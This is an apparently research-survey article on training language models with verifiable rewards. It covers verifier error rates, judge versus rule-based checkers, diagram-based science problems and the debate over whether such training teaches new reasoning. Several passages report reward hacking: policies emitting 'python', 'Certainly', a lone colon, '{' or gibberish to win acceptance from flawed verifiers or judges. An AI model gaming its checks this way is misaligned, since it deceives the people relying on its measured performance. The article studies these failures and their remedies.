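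False positives are far more dangerous when the model can exploit them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles with deliberately flawed verifiers. With a sound verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly".

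According to the survey, the damage in these experiments depended on how much the trigger raised the chance of a reward and how often the policy already produced the trigger. If a policy solves 60% of its problems, a trigger that always works raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1. A trigger that works half the time would lower it to 0.5, so training would not reinforce it, and the policy in the experiment did ignore such a trigger.

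J can't predict such a collapse. If 1% of wrong responses contain the trigger at the start of training and the verifier makes no other errors, ρ⁺ is 0.01 and J is at least 0.99. But those responses earn the full reward, so the policy produces more of them, and the false positive rate can rise to 100% as training continues.

The best-known natural examples involve model judges. Zhao and colleagues found judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon, and a policy trained against a susceptible judge ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Fixed programs can fail in the same way if they check the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles that required the policy to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule assigned to particular objects. The policy learned to list the labels, and from about step 250 its reward no longer tracked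 its real performance.

### Rules or a judge: two training comparisons

Both types of verifier have serious weaknesses, so the useful comparison is between the models they produce. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trained the same four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three verifiers on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists mostly of contest problems with short answers, while every answer in the Principia Collection is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. The general-verifier in the table is a published judge with 1.5 billion parameters, trained specifically to compare answers. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 13.3%:

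| Verifier during training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier hardly matters when answers are short, but it determines whether training works when they are complicated. The benefit of the large judge also appears on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, so it isn't an artefact of grading by another model. On the 2024 problems, the model trained on the Principia Collection scored 22.7% when GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier in training and 5.5% when Math-Verify was. However, the large judge takes a lot of compute, because a full run of 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and 32 responses to each, requires about 8.2 million verdicts.

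Training with general-verifier made the model worse, even though the verifier agreed with human labels on 82.7% of the VerifyBench items. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. The model seems to have exploited a false positive, but the paper doesn't compare the reward with an independent check during training, so the cause remains uncertain.

The same judge did well in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where it reviewed only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. They also built a judge of their own by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. Each score below comes from the best saved version of the policy:

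| Training data | Test | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With their own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, harder mathematics | The same six | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| General science | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

Before training, the model scored 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, so training with the home-made judge taught it nothing useful about science. The judge's extra training had raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. But after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

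Having the judge review only rejected responses doesn't prevent this trick, because the rules reject gibberish and the judge then reviews it. So general-verifier's different results in the two projects more likely come from the data or the policy. Long, complicated answers may have given the policy more ways to produce responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were the easiest to fool, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 78% of one kind. The xVerify judges, which give a verdict immediately, accepted at most about 1% of each of the six kinds the paper highlights. When an xVerify judge and the rules together supplied the reward, it stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

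A judge can have weaknesses that training doesn't expose. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge from DeepSeek accepted 24% of answers that contained only an empty symbol, yet no policy exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness.

### Remedies and their costs

Some errors cost almost nothing to fix. A line of code that strips a final full stop would remove many of the rejections in the audit of rewritten answers. Gupta and Joshi collect results for more elaborate remedies:

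| Remedy | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A small judge for rejected answers (*TinyV*) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step; nobody has reported its false positive rate |
| xVerify in place of Math-Verify | 0.8 points | Far more accurate on fixed tests, but hardly better as a reward |
| Correcting the update for known error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real checker | Fails when wrong references match the policy's own mistakes |
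| Training a judge on the tricks that fool it | Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42 | New tricks still work 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repairing the 18 worst test suites for code | Removed about half of the false positives in the reward | Covers only what someone has audited |
| Using a trusted verifier at every tenth step | Training slowed down but no longer stalled | Preventing a collapse took one at every second step |

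The correction for known error rates follows from the formula for J. Since the average reward is ρ⁺ + Jc, the training code can replace each reward r with

r′ = (r − ρ⁺)/J

which equals c on average. In the general science example, an accepted response would count as 2.15 and a rejected one as −0.02. This doesn't rescue any particular correct response that the checker rejected. It pays the accepted ones more to make up for it, and the smaller J is, the more the update depends on a few lucky responses. The code has to apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalisation would cancel it. A variant by Cai and colleagues needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated by sending a tenth of the rejected responses to a small judge.

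In Zhu and Kang's experiments, rechecking the reference answers was the only remedy that worked when those answers were wrong. Developers have to notice exploitable false positives before they can fix them, and the training data may not reveal them, because the logs record a 1 for any accepted response, whether it is correct or wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a training system observes is not enough, in general, to detect accepted errors or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct responses.

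One proposed solution is to audit some responses to see whether they are actually correct, and to use the results to add a correction to the training update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for errors, it makes the errors the verifier accepted less probable and correct responses more probable. This worked in experiments with simple decision problems and with a language model, even when the audits covered only some of the responses.

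No remedy in the survey has been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each covered only one task or a few models.

### What to report, and how far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone who publishes a training result with a verifier should report:

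- the verifier's name, version and settings, and how often it returned no verdict
- both error rates, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and the end of training
- a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward
- results from the last saved version as well as the best one, with repeated runs
- results for more than one family of models, and for a baseline with random rewards

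Verifier errors are worth measuring twice because they can change during training. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Nobody has shown how far this applies to rule-based checkers.

The last item on the list addresses a weakness in the evidence. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

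One explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from memory, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gain to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the model, and the dispute is unresolved. A Qwen model that improves despite a bad verifier may therefore be relying on what it learned in earlier training. Physics or chemistry problems that weren't in its training data would be a harder test of how much verifier error it can tolerate.

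## Diagrams, images and other content that is not text

Many science problems include a figure, and some ask for one. Suppose a question shows resistors of 6 Ω and 3 Ω in parallel and asks for their combined resistance, which is 2 Ω. One response misreads the drawing as a series circuit and adds the resistances to get 9 Ω. Another recognises the parallel connection but adds the resistances anyway. An answer checker can't distinguish the misread diagram from the physics error, because both give 9 Ω. GRPO then makes the correct reading of the drawing less probable along with the mistake that followed. A response that ignores the figure and guesses that the resistors are in parallel, as they often are in exams, earns the full reward.

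If a question asks for a drawing of a circuit, the answer may be a grid of pixels, with no number or formula for a program to parse.

### Olympiad problems with figures

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns each image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. For P1-VL (February 2026), Luo and colleagues trained two such models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on 8,033 physics problems, 5,513 of them with figures. They removed problems whose answer was a diagram.

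They designed a hybrid verifier from SymPy, Math-Verify's rules and a model judge, but used only the rules during training, to limit reward hacking. The reward was the average over a problem's parts. They also kept the image encoder fixed, because the problems weren't designed to teach the models to read images.

The models were tested on the theory papers of 13 physics olympiads from 2024 and 2025. One question requires contestants to measure bubbles in a picture and estimate their speed. The larger model's average rose from 33.9 to 39.3 points out of 52.9, enough for twelve gold medals and one silver. The smaller model's average rose from 29.7 to 35.0, with nine golds and four silvers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked both the answers and the steps, and each problem received the higher of the two marks.

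These results don't show how much the models improved at reading figures. The larger model also gained 8.0 points out of 100, and the smaller one 9.1, on a separate text-only science olympiad benchmark. Better reasoning could therefore explain much of the improvement on the physics papers.

*Physics-R1* (May 2026) raises the same question. Yang built three verifiers for it:

- An audit looks for test problems that also appear in the training data. It compares word sequences, then uses numerical representations of meaning to find paraphrases, and finally asks a language model whether each suspicious pair is really the same problem.
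- The answer checker described earlier supplies the training reward.
- A marking system for the tests combines a strict program with a more lenient model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The audit checks only the text of problems, so it can't detect whether two problems share a figure. It found 134 near-duplicates of test problems in SciInstruct, a public training set that had passed a check of word sequences alone. Yang's audited corpus has 6,432 problems, and a separate test set, PhysOlym-A, has 500 olympiad problems.

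Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on PhysOlym-A from 8.0% to 26.3%, averaged over three runs. The paper attributes part of this gain to better use of evidence from several images, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that every model was tested without images. Also, 13.9% of the problems were impossible to judge because their reference solutions were marking schemes or consisted only of a figure.

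Whether the plain right-or-wrong reward beats partial credit also depends on the judge. With Claude as judge, the right-or-wrong reward led by up to 8.9 points. When Yang had an open model, Qwen3-32B, mark the responses behind that 8.9-point gap, partial credit led 53.5% to 51.9%. Yang suggests that a lenient judge accepts well-formatted answers that are nearly right.

### Training with the images removed

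The direct way to find out whether training teaches a model to look is to remove the images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did this with Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained a three-billion-parameter model under four conditions, with three runs of each, and tested the results both with the real diagrams and with grey rectangles in their place:

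| Shown with each training question | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested with grey rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Text derived from the diagram | 17.1 points | 2.4 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |

The untrained model scored 17.5% with diagrams and 9.0% with grey rectangles. Training on grey rectangles produced about half of the gain from training on real diagrams. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%, give or take about 14 points.

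The right-hand column shows that the trained models do use the diagrams. They seem to have become better at reasoning about what they could already see. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the gain, because the proportion was still about half on questions where the checker could extract an answer from the untrained model's response.

To measure perception more directly, Ye and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one fact and have different correct answers to the same question. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that gives the same answer regardless of the image scores zero. Training on real diagrams improved the small model's score for reading a value at a marked place by 14.3 points, and training on grey rectangles improved it by almost as much, 13.8 points. The model's ability to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate hardly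 changed.

Longer training did some harm. In two 400-step runs that also trained the image encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the score for finding named points fell from the untrained model's 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. An answer reward did not reveal this loss. The larger model, trained for a shorter time with real diagrams, improved slightly at finding named points.

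### Questions that require the figure

An ordinary answer checker can still reward a model for using the figure, if the question can't be answered without it. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points from programs, which supply exact answers. In one example, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the paired plot, so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6 while the question stays the same. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it first.

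The training set had 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. Without the images, the seven-billion-parameter model answered only 0.3% of them correctly. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for the right format. As usual, the verifier marked each response separately.

On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. In four runs with grey rectangles, 30 steps produced almost no gain. When a caption revealing the answer was added to the training images, the gain was nearly two thirds smaller, so the images have to be necessary for earning the reward.

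This is good evidence that the choice of questions can make up for a verifier that checks only the answer. But a plot of labelled points is much simpler than most exam figures, and a developer who starts from scanned textbooks has no program to generate a twin with.

### Rewarding perception separately

Another approach is to have the policy describe the image and to reward that description. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompt the policy to separate its observations from its reasoning. A text-only model is then given the question and the observations, but not the image. If it answers correctly, the policy receives a perception reward.

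In the resistor example, the description "6 Ω and 3 Ω in series" leads the text-only model to 9 Ω, so it earns nothing. The description "6 Ω and 3 Ω in parallel" leads to 2 Ω and earns the reward, even if the policy itself went on to add the resistances. The total reward is

R = R_O + λR_P

where R_O is the reward for the final answer, R_P is 0 or 1 for perception, and λ sets the weight of perception. If the answer is wrong but the description passes, the training code also reduces the penalty on the description's tokens. It replaces their advantage A, which is negative, with A + α|A|. With A = −0.6 and α = 0.5, the result is −0.3.

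This test separates two errors that an answer checker can't distinguish, but it has weaknesses. If the policy includes "the combined resistance is 2 Ω" among its observations, the text-only model can copy it. The prompt reserves that part of the response for information from the image, and the reward penalises long descriptions, but a short statement of the answer could still pass. If the question can be answered without the image, even a useless description may pass. The text-only model can also fail to solve the problem from a good description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some images, such as mazes, are hard to put into words. They also use a language model to compare the answers, so the method isn't rule-based.

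Other work from 2026 also rewards perception in its own right. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes several such methods, including Perception-R1, which scores how faithfully a response reports the visual evidence. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model to encourage correct intermediate statements about the image. *PDCR* (2026) needs no outside model because it rewards a step for increasing the policy's own confidence in the reference answer. Most steps are textual and would dominate a shared average, so the method sorts steps into two groups by how much they depend on the image and normalises each group separately. All of these rewards depend on a model's estimates, not on a fixed rule.

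### Checking a description in place of the picture

A program can check a figure if the developer asks for a formal description of it. For an electrical circuit, this is a netlist, which lists each component with the points it connects. The two readings of the resistor drawing become:

```
parallel            series
R1  a  b  6         R1  a  c  6
R2  a  b  3         R2  c  b  3
```

Here a and b are the terminals, and c is the point between the resistors in the series circuit. A program can compare the connections with those in a reference netlist, allowing for different names for the points, or use a circuit simulator to compute the resistance. The same idea works for other figures:

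| Figure | Formal description | What a program can compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | Netlist | Connections and component values | A confusing layout |
| Molecule | Graph of atoms and bonds | Whether the graphs match when the atoms are renumbered | The arrangement in space, unless the graph records it |
| Plot | Code that redraws it | Data, axis ranges and labels | Labels that overlap |

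Comparing a figure's data is better than comparing its pixels, because a correct plot in a different colour or font would fail a pixel test. The policy's description can be the answer to a drawing task or a transcription of a figure in the question. The program needs a reference description to check a transcription.

### A quantum circuit

A quantum circuit diagram shows each qubit, a quantum system with two levels, as a horizontal line. Boxes on the line are gates, which act from left to right, and each gate is a unitary matrix. Suppose a drawing shows one qubit with the gates H, X and H, where

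H = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and X = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The task is to find a single gate that does the same thing. A program multiplies the matrices:

XH = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

HXH = ½ [[2, 0], [0, −2]] = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

The result is the Z gate. Matrices multiply in the opposite order to the drawing, but this makes no difference here because the sequence is the same in both directions.

To compare a reference circuit U with a response V on n qubits, the program tests whether

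|Tr(U†V)| / 2ⁿ = 1

where Tr is the trace and U† is the conjugate transpose of U. If both matrices are Z, the product is the identity, the trace is 2, and the result is 2/2 = 1. If the response leaves out the last H, the result is 0.

Because the test takes an absolute value, it ignores global phase, a factor such as −1 or i that multiplies the whole matrix and changes no measurement probability. It therefore treats the gates Z and −Z as equal. This is wrong if the circuit is part of a larger one and acts only when another qubit is in a particular state, because the phase then has measurable effects. In that case, the program has to include the other qubit in the comparison.

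For unitary matrices, the result is 1 only if they are equal up to a global phase. But the non-unitary matrix [[2, 0], [0, 0]] also gives 1 when compared with Z, so a program that accepts matrices as answers must first check that they are unitary. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since the matrix for 10 qubits has about a million entries and the matrix for 30 has about 10¹⁸.

The test can pass a circuit description even when the policy has misread the drawing. If the policy misreads H, X, H as X, Z, X, every gate is wrong, but the transcription passes because HXH = Z and XZX = −Z differ only by a global phase. To test reading, the program has to compare the policy's list of gates with a stored list of the gates in the drawing.

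Without a reference, the program can only compare the response's answer with the response's own transcription of the drawing. If the drawing shows the gates H, Z, H, the circuit equals X. A response that transcribes them as H, X, H and concludes that the circuit equals Z is wrong, but it passes because its answer matches its transcription.

If a program drew a circuit diagram, the same program can supply the list of gates. A person or a model has to transcribe a scanned figure, and any mistake becomes an error in the reference. Qu and colleagues left circuit diagrams out of QuantumQA.

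### A trained judge for generated images

Image generators usually produce pixels without a formal description, so a model has to judge the result. In September 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do this (*SciGen-Verifier*). Given the task and the image, the model decides whether the image is correct, explains why, and suggests a correction if needed.

The developers used formal descriptions to create some of the test data. Where they had the code for a figure, a language model changed the code to introduce an error, such as a wire that bypasses a resistor. For other figures, an image editor introduced the error, or a language model changed the task but not the image, for example by replacing "parallel" with "series". The final benchmark has 1,350 examples, each approved by two experts in the subject.

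The model first learned from 48,311 examples written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts, together with the share of points on a checklist that its reasoning covered, such as whether a curve passes through the origin. In a second stage, language models also marked its explanations and corrections. Only the reward for the verdict is rule-based, since a program can compare a yes or no with the label. The accuracy of the verdicts was:

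| Judge | Following instructions | Reasoning problems | Scientific knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGen-Verifier | 75.6% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.3% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| OmniVerifier-7B, trained on general images | 45.3% | 61.3% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

SciGen-Verifier matches a much larger model on average, but only because of its lead on scientific knowledge. No problem or image appears in both its training data and the benchmark, but both were drawn from the same sources, so its accuracy may be lower on other kinds of figure. It suggested a valid correction in 57.4% of cases, compared with 64.8% for Qwen3.8-Max.

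These error rates are high for a training reward. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, an accuracy of 86.3% would leave 73% of a perfect verifier's signal, and 75.6% would leave about half. A generator could also learn to produce wrong images that the judge accepts. Chen and colleagues demonstrate a safer use, in which the judge criticises an image and the generator revises it. The generator's parameters don't change, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

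## Exploratory reasoning and questions without a fixed answer

A program can check a circuit against a reference netlist, but there is no correct reference for a solver's search for an answer. Long responses from reasoning models often include guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections, as a physicist's notebook does.

### A wrong turn and its correction

Suppose someone pushes a frictionless swing in time with its own motion, starting from rest. In suitable units the displacement x obeys x″ + x = cos t, and the task is to find x(t). One response begins with an ansatz, an assumed form for the solution, that turns out to be wrong:

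1. The swing follows the push, so x = A cos t + B sin t.
2. Then x″ + x = 0.
3. That can't equal cos t, so the form in line 1 is wrong.
4. Try x = t(A cos t + B sin t).
5. Then x″ + x = 2B cos t − 2A sin t.
6. So A = 0, B = ½ and x = ½ t sin t.

The answer is right. The table compares this response with three others under three checks. The strict step check uses the formula of Jaiswal and colleagues, e/(n + 1), where e is the position of the first error and n is the number of lines. The last check, invented for illustration, gives half the reward for the answer and half for the share of lines that are correct or later withdrawn.

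| Response | Final answer | Strict step check | Check that credits corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 4 to 6 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All six lines | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Lines 1 to 3, then gives up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Line 1, then a miscalculation that leads to ½ cos t | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The final-answer check doesn't score the search, so it gives the same reward to the last two responses, although one of them found a real contradiction. The strict check is worse because it ranks the response that corrected its error and solved the problem below the two that failed. All three make their first error in line 1, and the formula penalises the longest one.

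Line 1 is false as a claim about the swing but harmless as a supposition, so whether it is an error depends on how the check interprets it. If it is a supposition, lines 1 to 3 prove that no solution has that form. Proof assistants make this distinction because their users mark where an assumption begins and ends. In ordinary prose, a program can confirm line 2 with SymPy, but it also has to determine that line 3 withdraws line 1 and that nothing later depends on line 1. Developers could have the policy tag its abandoned attempts, which would make this much easier.

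This kind of check should remove the penalty for a corrected error but not add a bonus. In a group of correct responses, even a tiny bonus would dominate the update, as a format bonus does in a group of wrong ones, and the policy would learn to insert mistakes and then correct them.

Judging by an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), rewarding phrases that sound like self-correction is no better, because pausing helps only where something needs checking. Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response after RLVR, up from 0.3 before. But forcing the model before RLVR to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 4.5%.

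### Teaching a model to search

A model can't learn to backtrack by imitating examples that contain no backtracking. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that QuantumQA has this limitation, since its solutions are polished derivations written after the fact, without trial and error or self-correction. They plan to give its harder problems to stronger models, collect long reasoning traces, and keep those that agree with the verified solutions. This would add exploratory reasoning to the data, but filtering only by result would also keep traces with pointless or invalid detours.

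The alternative is a process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps. To score self-correcting reasoning, it would need training examples in which good steps follow bad ones. If the labels treat everything after the first error as wrong, the model will learn the strict rule shown in the table.

Process reward models generally have a poor record as training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against one with GRPO that lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so it had earned much of the gain through style. In another experiment, a model's score on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. A third study found that a process reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. Reward hacking didn't occur when developers used the process reward model only for groups in which every response had failed. Credit for a promising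 but unfinished search would also be most useful in those groups.

A final-answer reward doesn't even ensure that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests the reasoning in two ways. One test cuts the reasoning short and measures how much the model's predicted answers change. The other has a second model infer the answer from the reasoning alone. As the title indicates, training on outcomes doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is causally important or verifiable, and the study adds rewards for both properties.

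### Does RLVR teach new reasoning?

If a reward scores only the final answer, training may only make the policy repeat searches it could already carry out. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 1% and its average pass@256 is 92%. If training raises the first problem to 50% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 25%, but average pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

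Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved.

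Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is that base models assign high probability to the trained models' responses, but that analysis covers only two AIME problems. The pass@k results are stronger evidence, and newer work on small Qwen models is consistent with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

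Much of the gain also comes from a small number of token choices. Zhang and colleagues let untrained Qwen3-4B write a response, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Forcing the response to begin with "Alright", as the trained model's did, recovered 35%. Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, in *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, significantly improved mathematics scores by optimising only the opening tokens, for example the first 32, and leaving the rest to the original model. The opening often determines which strategy a response follows, so RLVR works partly by selecting a better strategy.

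Most of the replies use tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had learned. One rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a". After RLVR, the model could turn "bae" into "a" in one step, which is valid but appeared nowhere in its training data. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts before RLVR but reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts afterwards. These problems are hard only because the ordinary solution is too long for the token limit, so the model learned a shorter procedure for something it could already do in small steps, which is still more than repeating an old solution. The same thing happened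 when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify Boolean circuits.

The reward in these experiments depended on the format and the last symbol, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it. Models trained to imitate successful responses copied many of these shortcuts. Models trained with GRPO produced far fewer, because GRPO also lowers the probability of whatever is more common in the failed responses to the same problem. An outcome reward can therefore improve the reasoning steps indirectly if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers.

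Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths* (not the lead author of QuantumQA), shows how much RLVR depends on what a model can already do. The task combines two operations on five-digit strings: move the first digit to the end, and add 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly on its own but never solved a held-out combination. RLVR then taught the combinations to Gemma-3-1B but not to the two Qwen models. Before RLVR, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was evidently enough for RLVR to work. Qwen3-1.7B needed 100 worked examples of combinations first, after which RLVR raised its success rate from 6% to 45%.

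Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in larger models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 in mathematics but raised it on BoxNet, a task from another collection that Qwen seldom solved at first. Some results from the three studies, before and after RLVR, are:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
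|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | AIME | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256) |
| Qwen3-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | AIME | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% (256) |
| Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues) | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (1,024) |
| Gemma-3-1B (Qu) | Combined operations | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% (64) |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Qu), no worked combinations | Combined operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% (64) |

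Higher pass@k at large k doesn't prove that a strategy is new, since RLVR may have made a very rare one common. Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's responses to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses is a small sample, and a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

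### Longer training, more attempts and outside help

Some researchers think the limit comes from training too briefly or too narrowly. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that stopped improving after 3,000 steps. In *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the same model began improving again when the number of responses per problem rose from 16 to 512. This is plausible because a solution that the model finds once in 200 attempts has an 8% chance of appearing among 16 responses and a 92% chance among 512. More attempts help with rare solutions, but training still can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces.

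A teacher can supply solutions that a model does not find on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on structured solutions to them, and continued with GRPO. Over three rounds, average pass@256 in mathematics rose by 9.8 points across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with plain RLVR. This supports Yue and colleagues more than it refutes them, since they had also found that learning from a stronger model expands what a model can solve.

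Random rewards, the extreme case, carry no information about the problems, so the improvement they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have come from something already in the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. This suggests that the model had memorised test problems, but the limit on update size could also explain the improvement. Random rewards should push the policy equally in all directions, but the limit acts unevenly and strengthens existing tendencies, such as this model's tendency to reason by writing code. Other researchers argue that the uneven push is too small to matter and report gains in non-Qwen models.

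The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. RLVR reinforces solutions that the policy samples, and in mathematics the base model can already produce most of them. But when the policy has the component skills and occasionally combines them successfully, RLVR can teach it procedures that the base model would almost never produce. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about how the largest laboratories' models acquired their abilities.

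### Questions with no reference answer

These experiments all had an answer to check, but much scientific work doesn't. The equation for the swing leaves out friction, so it predicts that the motion grows without limit. That is a good approximation for the first few pushes but useless for predicting how high the swing will eventually go. A program can work out the consequences of a model with or without friction, but which one to use depends on the purpose. There can also be several good ways to propose a hypothesis, design an experiment or explain a result, and a correct response may not resemble any of the examples a developer has stored.

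If a question has a short answer that nobody has recorded, the policy's own majority answer can serve as the reference. The rewards can be accurate even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is wrong, most of the other responses are usually wrong too, and they correctly get no reward. Over long runs on large training sets, however, this kind of reward collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings. The policy becomes increasingly confident in its own mistakes. Checking some of the answers against an outside source prevents much of the damage.

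### Rubrics

For explanations and designs, developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge marks one by one. A rubric for explaining why a reaction slows down might give two points for saying that the reactants are running out and two for linking this to fewer collisions between molecules. The judge can mark several small questions more consistently than one large one, and the model being trained gets partial credit.

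Rubric scoring can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric contains the wrong criteria. Gupta and Joshi measured both kinds of error. Compared with a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of unmet criteria on science questions and wrongly denied 4.4% of met ones. On medical questions the rates were 10.3% and 6.8%. During training with the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%, so the policy was evidently learning to satisfy the judge.

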